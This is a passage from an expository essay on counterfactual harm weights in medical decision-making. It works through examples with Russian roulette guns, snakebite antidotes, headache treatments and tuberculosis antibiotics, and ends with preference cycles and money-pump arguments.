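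The same problem arises in cases philosophers call pre-emption. In *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics*, Fritzsche and Unruh (2026) imagine that Ana punches Bob, but Celia would have punched him with the same result if Ana had not. Bob seems to suffer harm, yet he is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. A patient who dies of the harsh treatment shortly before the disease would have killed them is in a similar position. Fritzsche and Unruh do not think such cases refute the counterfactual account, since its defenders have replies and rival accounts face counterexamples too.

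Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation designed to handle pre-emption. On their analysis, the harsh treatment causes every death that follows it, so it harms 20% of patients rather than 10%. They also compare each treatment with all the alternatives at once and treat a cure as the standard that patients can expect. The gentle treatment then harms 16% of patients, because 80% of the 20% who die after it would have survived with the harsh one. A doctor who minimised harm on this measure could still choose the treatment with lower survival. If the gentle treatment's cure rate fell to 50%, a quarter of its patients would die and it would harm 20%, the same as the harsh treatment. At any higher cure rate the doctor would prefer the gentle treatment, even if its survival rate were barely above 75%, compared with 80% for the harsh one.

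Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so not treating would be preferable to the harsh treatment. This is true for a doctor who minimises harm and ignores benefit. A doctor who weighs harm against benefit withholds the harsh treatment only if w is above 4.

The cause-of-death reply therefore works in the opening example, provided that doctors can tell the causes apart. If a drug raised the risk of an ordinary heart attack, a post-mortem might not show which deaths it had caused. A standard utility can represent a concern about what the doctor did to the patient, but a concern about whether the patient died when they would otherwise have lived requires H.

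### Whether "first, do no harm" supports the rule

Ben-Michael and colleagues read the medical maxim "first, do no harm" as a harm weight. Koch and colleagues find the same reading in Bordley, in Richens and colleagues, and in Christy and Kowalski. Richens and colleagues say the duty not to harm patients takes priority over the duty to benefit them.

In May 2026, Mikhaeil argued in *The Application Matters* that the maxim does not support this reading. It appears in neither the Hippocratic Oath nor the other Hippocratic writings. Mikhaeil relies on a 2005 history by Cedric Smith, who traced it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. Mikhaeil also quotes Louis Lasagna, a twentieth-century American physician who helped rethink the Oath. Lasagna objected that a doctor who obeyed the maxim literally would have to deny everyone important treatment, because only inert remedies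 are certain to be harmless. He wanted doctors to weigh possible gains against possible harm.

Lasagna's objection is decisive against an infinite harm weight, which would rule out any treatment with H above 0. It does not count against w = 2, because a doctor with that weight still balances gains against harms. Mikhaeil concedes that supporters of counterfactual utilities do not take the maxim literally, but argues that its obscure origin then becomes a problem, because no wider tradition explains what it means or why anyone should follow it.

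The Hippocratic *Epidemics I* contains a related instruction to physicians, "to help, or at least to do no harm". The surrounding passage describes medicine as a craft that involves the disease, the patient and the physician. Mikhaeil reads the instruction as an individual physician's commitment to an individual patient. It concerns the physician's character and obligations, and rules out acting against the patient's medical well-being even for the sake of some other good. On this reading, it gives no method for adding up deaths across a population, which is what B and H require.

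This removes one argument for the harm weight but doesn't show that the weight is wrong, since a doctor might have other grounds for treating a death caused as worse than a death not prevented. The maxim can also be interpreted differently. Sarvet and Stensrud draw on the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who connect the duty not to impose risks of harm with a standard of due care. If trials show that two treatments have equal death rates, a doctor can meet that standard with either one, even though some patients who die would have lived with the other. On this view, a doctor does harm by choosing a treatment with worse expected results, given what the doctor can know about the patient. The harsh treatment then does no harm compared with no treatment, and the maxim gives no reason to prefer a gentle treatment with 70% survival.

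The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not match H. Many people think it worse to kill than to let die, and Sarvet and Stensrud describe the harm weight in these terms, as a way of treating errors of commission as worse than errors of omission. But a doctor who gives the harsh treatment does something fatal to all 20 patients who react to it, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed. What counts as an omission can also depend on the description. A reader commenting on Mikhaeil's post observed that we can often exchange act and omission by describing the act as overriding an existing plan. The same reader asked why anyone should endorse a rule that makes everybody's prospects worse before they know which group they will be in. In many familiar examples of killing and letting die, one person dies so that others may live, whereas here each patient risks a fatal reaction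 for their own better chance of survival.

Mikhaeil adds that the patient should help weigh the benefits and risks, because a physician's technical knowledge gives no authority over the patient's values. A patient may reasonably dread a fatal reaction more than death from the disease and accept a lower chance of survival to avoid it. But a doctor who sets w to 2 because of the maxim makes that choice for every patient, including those who would prefer an 80% chance of survival to a 70% chance.

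## Two snakebite antidotes: does it matter whether the victims are fixed in advance?

A doctor who sets a harm weight for everyone may be trading one patient's life for another's, whereas a roulette player risks only their own. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a medical case with the same probabilities as the two revolvers, and there they don't dispute the harm-weighted verdict. A certain snakebite kills anyone who goes untreated. The current antidote always works except in the 1/6 of the population with a particular genetic condition. A new antidote always works except in the 1/7 with a different condition, and the two conditions are statistically independent. Doctors must choose one antidote and give it to everybody.

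B and H are therefore the same as for the guns. Among 42 patients, switching to the new antidote saves the six who have only the condition that stops the old one from working, and kills the five who have only the condition that stops the new one from working. At w = 2 the score is again −1/21, so a doctor who follows the rule keeps the old antidote, and seven patients die instead of six.

Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two cases differently because the outcomes vary for different reasons. A patient's genes determine how each antidote would work, so the same antidote would have the same result after a second bite. A player who spun the same gun again might get a different result. The fraction 1/7 describes a difference between people in the snakebite case and uncertainty about each person's outcome in the roulette case.

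They also give a possible reason for keeping an antidote even though more people die with it. They compare the choice to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and suggest that "social engineering" of this kind reduces people's control over their own lives. They say this reasoning fails for the guns, because switching guns harms no identifiable patient. But it also does little to justify keeping the old antidote, because the doctor chooses one antidote for everybody, and patients have no more control if the doctor keeps the old one.

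### Averaging first and weighing afterwards

Scoring survival alone would avoid the bad advice about the guns. Gelman and Mikhaeil call this "too easy" because it also gives up the "do no harm" principle. They instead keep the harm weight but apply it to stochastic potential outcomes, which here are the player's chances of survival.

The player first averages over the spins, which gives 5/6 for the six-chamber gun and 6/7 for the seven-chamber gun. Only then does the player compare the two and apply the weight, counting a gain at half its size and a loss in full:

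0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84

The score is positive, so the player switches. The original calculation reversed these steps, scoring each combination of life and death and then averaging the scores. Both calculations use the same population and the same joint distribution of outcomes.

After the repair, a loss still counts twice as much as an equal gain. Swapping the seven-chamber gun for the six-chamber one scores −1/42, while the reverse swap scores 1/84. But when everybody faces the same two chances, this weighting cannot change a decision, because a gain is still positive when halved.

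The original rule also gives 1/84 if H is as small as the survival rates allow, which for these guns is 0. That was the case with the machine whose new gun fired only on numbers that were already fatal with the old one. The two rules agree in this way for any two survival rates, because the smallest possible H (s0 − s1, or 0 if that is negative) equals the loss that remains after averaging. A player who averages first therefore makes the same choices as one who assumes the greatest possible overlap between the deaths, but only the second player has to believe that the new gun spares everyone whom the old gun would have spared.

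### Where the chance comes in

To make this repair, Gelman and Mikhaeil drop part of what the statistician Donald Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Under this assumption, a person's outcome does not depend on other people's treatments. A treatment also has no hidden versions, so a person who takes it has one fixed outcome however they come to take it. Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the part about other people and drop the fixed outcome. In a blog post, *epidemiologist donna spiegelman sez sutva is mostly not necessary* (June 2026), Gelman agreed with Spiegelman that real outcomes are stochastic.

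Gelman had come to this view in 2021 through an exchange with Andrew Vickers about the game with two coins. Vickers disliked sorting people into types by something that has yet to happen. He wrote that nobody says there are six types of people, those who would throw a 1 with a die, those who would throw a 2, and so on. He thought the game closely resembled chemotherapy after cancer surgery, which reduces the number of cells that might mutate and spread, much as the intervention in the game removes a coin. Gelman answered that types make sense when a treatment's effect depends on some real but unobserved feature of the patient, and proposed a model in which some variation comes from patients and some from chance. The antidotes and the revolvers are the two extremes of that model.

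With the repair, the player in Vickers's game gives up a coin whatever the harm weight, because doing so raises every player's chance of survival.

Another correspondent, Ang Yu, suggested placing the randomness in the intervention instead of the outcome. In an exchange published with *Survey Statistics* on Gelman's blog, Yu described the pistol as the intervention and the bullet as the treatment. The pistol delivers a random treatment, but once we know whether a bullet is in the firing chamber, the player's fate is certain. The player's chance of survival is still 5/6 or 6/7, and Yu said that the two descriptions differ "in naming, not substance".

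Gelman replied that chance can enter in both places. A herb gathered in the wild may contain a lot of the active ingredient or hardly any, and even a potent sample may not work every time. The ingredient might also work for some people and not others. Mikhaeil liked stochastic outcomes because they let the analyst choose which uncertainty to average out before applying the utility. This choice is useful for modelling, but if the utility includes a harm weight, it also affects the advice. The doctor should then switch antidotes if the analyst averages over the patients' genes, but not otherwise.

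### Customers with unlucky numbers

Gelman and Mikhaeil use a deliberately odd business case to test where to draw the line. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6. If it intervenes, it will instead lose every customer whose number is divisible by 7.

This example needs no independence assumption, because the customers lost either way are those whose numbers are divisible by 42. If the numbers are evenly spread, that is 1/42 of customers, and the intervention keeps 6/42 who would have left and loses 5/42 who would have stayed. The company could list both groups today. Yet Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to average first, as with the guns, because the two groups do not differ in any relevant way. They conclude that the right model depends partly on the reason for wanting an asymmetric utility.

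| Case | What settles the outcome | Could anyone list the victims beforehand? | Do Gelman and Mikhaeil average first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolvers | A spin after the choice | No | Yes |
| Antidotes | Genes | Only with a genetic test | No |
| Customers | Social Security number | Yes | Perhaps |

This makes their contrast between the guns and the antidotes harder to sustain. They had excused the guns because no particular person could be identified as lost, but the company can identify every customer it will lose. The customer case depends instead on whether the trait matters for anything else. By that standard, a genetic condition that only stops an antidote from working is as arbitrary as a number divisible by 7.

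The verdict would be easier to defend if the condition did matter. For example, it might be common in a community that already has poor medical care, so the new antidote would shift deaths onto that community. But that objection is about fairness between groups, and a doctor could act on it by giving extra weight to survival in the disadvantaged community, without comparing any one person's potential outcomes.

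### Headaches: some of each

Most treatments fall between the extremes. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine two kinds of headache patient. Migraine patients never respond to the current treatment, while the others respond with some probability. A new treatment helps some migraine patients but works less well for everyone else. They give no figures, so suppose that 30 patients in 100 have migraine and that the chances of relief are these:

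| Treatment | 30 migraine patients | 70 other patients | Expected number relieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0% | 60% | 42 |
| New | 50% | 50% | 50 |

If we average first, each migraine patient's chance of relief rises by 50 percentage points and each remaining patient's falls by 10. Switching has an expected gain of 15 patients and an expected loss of 7, so B is 15% and H is 7%. At w = 2 the doctor switches, because 15 is more than twice 7.

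If we instead give each patient fixed outcomes and assume independence among the 70, then 21 of them would get relief only from the current treatment and 14 only from the new one. With the migraine patients included, B is 29% and H is 21%, and the doctor stays with the current treatment. Most of that H comes from patients who had the same chances but different luck. Averaging first removes that part and keeps only the losses of patients whose chances fall.

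The weight can still reduce the number of people who benefit. At w = 3, the doctor keeps a treatment that relieves 42 patients when another would relieve 50, because three times 7 is 21, which is more than 15. The repair cannot raise H and often lowers it, but it does not guarantee the best average result when people differ. Gelman and Mikhaeil intend this, because they want to avoid the advice about the guns while keeping a "do no harm" policy for differences between patients.

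The doctor must also decide which differences between patients to take into account. If nobody had distinguished migraine from other headaches, every patient would appear to have a 42% chance of relief under one treatment and 50% under the other, and the repaired rule would recommend switching at any weight. Gelman and Mikhaeil would still divide patients into two kinds when nobody knows which ones have migraine, because the treatment acts differently on them. The recommendation therefore depends on how much medical researchers have learned about who responds.

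### Three objections to the repair

Koch and colleagues raise three objections in the August 2026 version of their article. They use a yes-or-no form of the repaired utility, in which switching earns half a point if the new gun has the higher chance of survival and staying earns one point if the old gun does. The difference in favour of switching is then 0.5 instead of 1/84. Both numbers are positive, so the player takes the safer gun either way.

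They first object that there is more than one way to extend a rule about life and death to chances. When every outcome is either 1 for life or 0 for death, the original score for switching can also be written as a product. Write p0 and p1 for the outcomes with the old and new guns:

0.5 × (1 − p0) × p1 − p0 × (1 − p1)

This formula agrees with the yes-or-no form for all four kinds of people. But with the chances 5/6 and 6/7, it gives 3/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player again chooses the dangerous gun. Using the product form amounts to assuming that the outcomes are independent. Koch and colleagues show that infinitely many other formulas also match the yes-or-no form when each outcome is certain, but give different results when the outcomes are uncertain.

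Gelman and Mikhaeil have a partial answer. They defined their score from the start as a weighted difference between two utilities. If a gun's utility is the chance of surviving with it, this formula gives 1/84. But someone who starts from a table of scores for the four kinds of people has no such formula. The choice also matters in the headache example. The yes-or-no form counts the patients whose chances rise and those whose chances fall, but ignores the size of the changes. Chances rise for 30 patients and fall for 70, so at w = 2 a doctor using that form keeps the current treatment, while a doctor using the weighted difference switches to the new one.

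The next objection is that the repaired utility gives up the asymmetry it was meant to save. For the guns, it only compares the chances of survival, as a standard utility does, and Gelman and Mikhaeil had dismissed that solution as too easy. Koch and colleagues prove a general version of this point for two options. If a better chance of survival under an option never counts against it, and the preference switches from one option to the other at a single point, then the same choices can be reached by scoring each option separately on its own chance of survival.

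This is right about the guns, but the theorem does not show that every such score is neutral between the options. The theorem also covers the product form, and the equivalent score for that form uses no counterfactuals but still heavily favours the status quo. It values the new gun at its chance of survival, p1, and the old gun at 2p0/(1 + p0). A 5/6 chance of survival with the old gun then counts as 10/11, so the player switches only if the new gun has more than 11 chambers.

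The theorem also describes each decision by a single pair of chances. In the headache example at w = 3, the doctor refuses to raise the relief rate from 42% to 50%, but would agree if each of the 100 patients had those same chances. A score that depends only on the two overall rates cannot produce both decisions, so some of the asymmetry remains when patients differ.

The last objection concerns the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is unrelated to the statistical independence of outcomes. The axiom requires that someone who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. Koch and colleagues consider two populations. In population P, everyone would die under the status quo and live under the new option. In population Q, the outcomes are reversed. The yes-or-no form values the new option at 0.5 in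 P and 0 in Q, so it ranks the new option higher in P than in Q.

We now mix each of these with Q, using 40% of the original and 60% of Q. Mixing Q with itself changes nothing, so the new option is still worth 0. Mixing P with Q gives a 60% chance of survival under the status quo and 40% under the new option. Since 40% is lower, the yes-or-no form also values the new option at 0 in this mixture. The axiom requires a preference for the mixture that contains P, but the utility ranks the two equally.

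The counterexample works against the yes-or-no form but not against the formula Gelman and Mikhaeil used. Their formula gives switching a score of −0.2 in the mixture, where survival falls by 20 points, and −1 in Q, where it falls by 100, so it keeps the preference that the axiom requires. When everyone has the same chances, their score always rises with the gain in survival. It therefore ranks options by that gain, which satisfies the axiom, and its asymmetry doesn't affect the ranking.

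Koch and colleagues would restore consistency by making the extended utility additive, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for each option's chance. With two options, an additive utility leads to the same choices as some standard utility, but with three or more it can express preferences that no standard utility can. They also point out that the repair does not depend on real chance, because averaging first and weighing afterwards is also possible with fixed outcomes and gives the same recommendation.

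Gelman responded to the article by Koch and colleagues on his blog in May 2026. He expressed doubts about counterfactual utilities in general but did not discuss the repair. The abstract he quoted did not yet mention the repair's ambiguities.

### What the patient knows

A snakebite patient who does not know their own genes faces the same odds as the roulette player. Gelman and Mikhaeil themselves say that choosing for the whole population is equivalent to choosing for one such patient. If that patient wants to live, advice to take the old antidote is nonsensical for the same reason as the advice about the guns. The same reasoning applies to all 42 patients together. Before anyone has a genetic test, the new antidote gives each of them a better chance of survival, so a doctor who keeps using the old one overrides a unanimous preference.

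In discussions of rescue and public health, people often distinguish identified victims, whom we can name in advance, from statistical victims, whom we can only count. Many people will spend far more to save a trapped miner than to prevent one death in a large population. The snakebite victims are statistical, because neither the doctor nor the patients can name them, even though genes determine which patients they are. The distinction therefore does not separate the antidotes from the guns.

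A genetic test would identify the victims in advance, but it would also usually remove the dilemma. The doctor could give each patient an antidote that works, and only the one patient in 42 with both conditions would die. The dilemma returns if the hospital can stock just one antidote. Five patients in 42 then know that the switch would kill them and can object to it on their own behalf, but six others know that they will die without it. The five have the same complaint against the new antidote as the six have against the old one. To side with the five, the doctor needs a reason to favor the antidote already in use, and knowing who the victims are is not such a reason.

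To isolate the effect of timing, suppose the roulette host spins both cylinders before offering the choice of guns. Each gun's next shot is then fixed, although nobody knows what it is. If fixed outcomes called for the original calculation, the score would drop from 1/84 to −1/21 and the player should keep the six-chamber gun. But the player has learned nothing and the odds are the same. The customer case suggests that Gelman and Mikhaeil would average here too, since a bullet's position is no more relevant than a Social Security number. If so, the fact that outcomes are fixed cannot justify refusing the better antidote.

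### Whether a risk is itself a harm

After the repair, the harm weight applies to a fall in the chance of survival. Swapping the seven-chamber gun for the six-chamber one counts as a loss of 1/42 for every player, including those who fire and live. Philosophers disagree about whether those survivors have been harmed.

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires, the housemate sleeps through it, and the woman never does it again. Bowen assumes everyone will agree that the woman's action matters morally. Several philosophers, including Claire Finkelstein and John Oberdiek, explain this by saying that exposure to risk is itself harmful, for example because it frustrates the victim's desires or autonomy. Bowen rejects that explanation.

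The main argument against it concerns two people who have different risks of the same electric shock, 50% and 25%. Suppose the shock is a harm of 100 and the risks are proportional harms of 50 and 25. If both people then get the shock, their total harms are 150 and 125. Bowen finds this implausible because they suffered the same shock and seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein replies that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the shock makes one person worse off by only 50 and the other by 75, and Bowen sees no good reason for the same shock to do different amounts of damage.

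This does not make the repaired rule inconsistent, because the rule scores only the chance of death and does not also count the death itself. But if Bowen is right, the players who survive the worse gun have not been harmed, so the rule weighs risk rather than harm. A doctor may have good reasons to care about imposing risks, but "do no harm" does not express them. For one person with one pair of chances, the difference has no practical effect, since any positive weight on risk favours the safer gun.

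### When there is no fact about the other gun

A better argument for treating the guns differently from the antidotes is that, if the spin is truly random, it may not be true that a player who dies would have lived with the other gun.

*Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Pitcovski and Peet 2022) develops this problem for the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On the standard theory, a claim about what would have happened is true only if it holds in all the nearest possible worlds, which match the actual world until shortly before the event and obey the same laws of nature afterwards. In one of the paper's cases, Ruth plans to toss a coin at the next junction to choose between two roads. One probably leads to treasure and the other to kidnap and enslavement, but she dies before she gets there. Her life goes well in some of the nearest worlds where she survives and terribly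 in others, so there is no definite answer to whether death harmed her.

Pitcovski and Peet can accept that result for Ruth. They are more troubled by some interpretations of quantum mechanics, which imply a tiny chance of bizarre events almost anywhere. On those interpretations, when somebody dies at 20, a few of the nearest worlds in which they live on contain a freak event that leaves them in agony for decades. This means that even an ordinary early death is not definitely harmful.

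With the revolvers, the problem arises without any freak events. When a player dies using the seven-chamber gun, there are some nearest worlds where they survive with the six-chamber gun and others where they die. On the standard theory, neither "they would have lived" nor "they would have died" is then true. H therefore has no definite value, and a rule that needs it cannot be applied. The chances of survival are still definite, which is a reason to use them.

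Philosophers have proposed ways to restore a definite answer. One is to say that a single world is nearest as a matter of brute fact. Each player then has a fixed outcome with the unfired gun, though nobody could ever discover it. Another is to go by what happens in most of the nearest worlds. The player survives the six-chamber gun in five sixths of them, so every player who dies with the new gun would have lived with the old one, and H is 1/7. By the same test, no player who lives with the new gun would have died with the old one, so B is 0. The switch then appears to kill one player in seven and save nobody, even though it lowers the number of deaths. Pitcovski and Peet argue that theories which set aside untypical worlds generally go wrong when the actual world is untypical, as it is when a player dies, whichever gun is used.

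The antidotes do not have this problem, at least if we ignore freak events. The patient's genes were in place before the doctor chose, so all the nearest worlds share them, and a patient who dies of the new antidote would have lived with the old one. This supports Gelman and Mikhaeil's view that fixed outcomes describe the antidotes well but a future spin badly. But the same reasoning applies to guns that the host has already spun, because the bullets were in place before the player chose. H is then a definite 5/42 over many such games, and a player who wants to live should still take the gun with seven chambers.

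## Three tuberculosis treatments: cycles of preference and the money pump

The objection so far has been that the harm-weighted rule can lead its user to reject a better option. A more serious objection is that someone could exploit the rule to drain its user of money. Gelman and Mikhaeil write that if a decision rule is incoherent, it should be possible to construct a money pump against it, or some other scenario in which its advice is nonsensical. The rule's advice is nonsensical in the revolver example, but the example is not a money pump because the player refuses to trade.

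A money pump usually starts from a cycle of preferences, in which an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument*, give a hypothetical example of such a cycle among three treatments for tuberculosis. The example needs outcomes besides life and death.

### Each treatment beats another

The patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. A doctor can leave them untreated, give strong antibiotics, or give weak ones. The table ranks six outcomes from worst to best and shows how often each occurs.

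| Rank | Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2 | Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4 | Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5 | Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6 | Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

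Strong antibiotics prevent every death, but they cause nausea. Half the patients don't finish the long course and develop a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics have no side effects but cure few people.

With six outcomes, H becomes the share of patients who would do worse with the new treatment, by any amount, and B the share who would do better. No two treatments share an outcome, so every patient would do better or worse after a switch, and B + H = 1. Sawant and Stensrud first set the harm weight to 1, so the rule is to switch whenever B is at least as large as H.

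Moving from no treatment to strong antibiotics harms only the patients who would have kept a latent infection but now get a highly resistant one. Half of all patients get the resistant infection. Let p be the share of all patients who get it but would have died untreated. Then H is 1/2 − p. Only a sixth of patients die untreated, so p is between 0 and 1/6, and H is between 1/3 and 1/2.

Moving from strong to weak antibiotics harms only the patients whom strong antibiotics would cure and weak ones would not. Strong antibiotics cure half of all patients, and at most a sixth can be cured by both kinds, so H has the same limits.

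Switching from weak antibiotics back to no treatment benefits only patients who would have a resistant infection with the weak drugs and a latent one without them. Each of those outcomes occurs in 5/6 of patients, so both are true of at least 5/6 + 5/6 − 1 = 2/3 of patients and at most 5/6.

| Switch | Limits on B | Limits on H | B if independent | H if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
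| Strong to weak | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| Weak to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 | 25/36 | 11/36 |

A doctor who compares the treatments in pairs therefore prefers strong antibiotics to nothing, weak antibiotics to strong ones, and nothing to weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from nontransitive dice, where each die in a set beats the next and the last beats the first. Three dice with faces 1-4-4-4-4-4, 2-2-2-5-5-5 and 3-3-3-3-3-6 reproduce the figures for independent outcomes.

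The cycle barely depends on the joint distribution. Each of the first two comparisons becomes a tie only in an extreme case, such as when strong antibiotics would cure every patient who would die untreated. That is unlikely because frail patients usually do worse under any treatment.

Knowing everything about the patients would not remove the cycle either. A preprint of the article from December 2025 gives a joint distribution in which healthier patients tend to do better whichever treatment they receive. The version below corrects a misprint in the third row, where the preprint lists a cure under weak antibiotics, which would contradict the trial results.

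| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Latent (4) | Cure with side effects (5) | Cure without side effects (6) |
| 1/3 | Latent (4) | Cure with side effects (5) | Resistant to weak drugs (3) |
| 1/3 | Latent (4) | Resistant to strong drugs (2) | Resistant to weak drugs (3) |
| 1/6 | Death (1) | Resistant to strong drugs (2) | Resistant to weak drugs (3) |

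Each switch around the circle now benefits two thirds of the patients and harms one third.

### Many small gains against fewer large losses

The cycle arises because the doctor counts how many patients gain or lose, and ignores by how much. Being cured without nausea instead of with it counts as much as escaping death.

If each outcome is worth its rank, from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5. If outcomes are independent, switching from weak antibiotics to no treatment raises 25 of every 36 patients by one rank each and lowers the other 11 by a total of 25 ranks. The gains and losses cancel, but more patients gain than lose. The other two switches follow the same pattern.

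Expected standard utility avoids the cycle by giving each treatment a single number that doesn't depend on which treatment it is compared with. If strong antibiotics have a higher number than no treatment, and weak antibiotics have a higher number than strong antibiotics, then weak antibiotics must also have a higher number than no treatment. Interventionist harm is a fall in this number compared with the status quo, so it never produces a cycle either.

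However, the answer depends heavily on how much each outcome is worth, and somebody has to decide that. The first three rows below use scales from Sawant and Stensrud, and the last is based only on survival.

| Values of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
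| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

The second scale rates a cure far above any infection, so strong antibiotics come first. The third rates a latent infection nearly as high as a cure, which reverses the order. Sawant and Stensrud say that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments without changing the ranking of outcomes. A doctor who counts patients doesn't have to choose a scale, but counting treats every difference between outcomes as equally important.

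### Turning the cycle into a money pump

Suppose a patient follows the counting rule at w = 1 and believes the outcomes are independent. Treatment has not started, and the patient is down to receive none. A dealer offers three swaps, each for a fee of $1:

1. The patient pays to exchange no treatment for strong antibiotics, which would give a better outcome with probability 7/12.
2. The patient pays to exchange strong antibiotics for weak ones, again with a 7/12 chance of a better outcome.
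3. The patient pays to exchange weak antibiotics for no treatment, with a 25/36 chance of a better outcome.

The patient is back where they started and has lost $3. The dealer can then begin again.

The $1 fee does not deter the patient. The rule depends only on which outcome is better, and the health outcomes always differ. As long as $1 matters less to the patient than a step between two ranks, the fee never changes which outcome is better, so B and H stay the same.

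The money pump assumes that the patient judges each offer by itself. A patient who knows that exactly three offers are coming can reason backwards. They would pay to give up weak antibiotics at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave them with no treatment. They prefer strong antibiotics to no treatment, so they stop after the first swap, having paid $1 for an option they prefer to the one they started with.

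A dealer can still exploit this patient with a different sequence, the upfront money pump. The patient can pay $1 now for strong antibiotics, or wait. If they wait, they can take no treatment or wait again. If they wait twice, they can choose between strong and weak antibiotics, both free. At the last stage they would choose the weak ones, so at the middle stage they would compare no treatment with weak antibiotics and choose no treatment. At the start they therefore compare no treatment with strong antibiotics at $1, and pay for antibiotics they could have had free by waiting twice.

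Foresight alone therefore does not protect somebody with cyclic preferences. The patient could escape the money pump by planning to wait for the free antibiotics and sticking to the plan, even though they would prefer weak ones when the time came. They could also escape if their preference between two treatments depended on which other treatments were on offer. Money-pump arguments work only if both responses are irrational, and it is not obvious that either is.

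Few patients will meet such a dealer, but a hospital could go through part of the cycle without one. If it adopts whichever treatment wins the latest trial, it moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. The average value falls from 6.7 to 5.8 on the third scale in the table above, but rises from 4.2 to 5.0 on the second. On the second scale, the hospital has therefore gained overall, though it has abandoned its best treatment.

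### Why the revolvers cannot form a cycle

Sawant and Stensrud note that the problem disappears when outcomes are binary, because all benefits are then the same size. They explain this by noting that the counting rule agrees with the interventionist one when the harm weight w is 1, but a short proof covers every w of 1 or more.

When life and death are the only outcomes and w is at least 1, B > wH implies B > H, so every switch the user accepts raises the chance of survival. A series of accepted switches therefore can't return to the first option, because each option has a higher chance of survival than the one before it.

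The proof holds for any value of H the user assumes, so a doctor could assume independence for one switch and the greatest possible overlap for the next and still never return to an earlier treatment. With a finite number of options, a dealer can collect only a finite number of fees, and each fee pays for a switch that improves the chance of survival.

The roulette player's mistake, if it is one, is therefore to refuse an improvement. But the pattern of refusals breaks a requirement of classical decision theory. At w = 2 and with independent outcomes, the player won't exchange a six-chamber gun for a nine-chamber gun, or a nine-chamber gun for a 12-chamber gun, or make either exchange in reverse. If we read a refusal in both directions as indifference, the player is indifferent between six and nine chambers and between nine and 12, and so should be indifferent between six and 12. Yet the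 player will exchange six for 12.

The player refuses free swaps from 12 chambers to nine and from nine to six. If the player were indifferent and accepted them, then paid to get 12 back, these preferences would allow a money pump. The player's attachment to the current gun makes the preferences look inconsistent, but it also prevents the pump.

A harm weight below 1 would remove this protection. At w = 0.5, switching from six chambers to seven scores 6/42 − 0.5 × 5/42, and switching back scores 5/42 − 0.5 × 6/42. Both scores are positive, so a player using this weight would pay to switch back and forth between the guns forever.

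### Adding a harm weight to the tuberculosis example

The tuberculosis patient has no special attachment to the current treatment at w = 1, but does at higher weights. If outcomes are independent, the patient accepts each of the first two swaps only if 7/12 is greater than w times 5/12, so w must be below 1.4. The third swap has a higher ratio of benefit to harm, 25 to 11, and the patient accepts it at any weight below about 2.27.

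| Harm weight | No treatment to strong | Strong to weak | Weak to no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| 1.4 to just under 2.27 | Stay | Stay | Switch |
| 2.27 and above | Stay | Stay | Stay |

At w = 2 the money pump stops, because a patient who starts with no treatment refuses the first swap. But refusing leaves the patient with a one-in-six chance of dying within a year, which the antibiotics would reduce to zero. The patient refuses because the rule gives the same weight to a resistant infection in place of a latent one as to death in place of a cure.

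The preprint points out that, without the independence assumption, the limits on B and H do not determine the preference in the first two swaps for weights between 1 and 2. In the population of four groups described above, the ratio of B to H is exactly 2 to 1 for each swap, so the whole cycle remains for any weight below 2.

No set of three treatments can do better than that. As a patient moves around a circle of n treatments, the outcome ends where it began. If it improves at one step, it must get worse at another, so at most n − 1 of the steps can be improvements. Across all patients, the sum of B over the n switches is therefore at most n − 1 times the sum of H. But if the doctor accepts every switch, the sum of B must be more than w times the sum of H. Both can hold only if w is less than n − 1.

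A weight of 2 thus rules out any cycle among three treatments, but not among four. Suppose the patients fall into four equal groups, with outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| Group | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C | Treatment D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second quarter | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Third quarter | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Last quarter | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

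Switching from A to B raises three quarters of the patients by one rank and lowers the rest by three. The same is true of switching from B to C, C to D, and D back to A. Three quarters is more than twice one quarter, so a doctor with w = 2 who knew these groups would accept all four switches. A trial would find no difference between the treatments, because under each one, every outcome occurs in a quarter of the patients.

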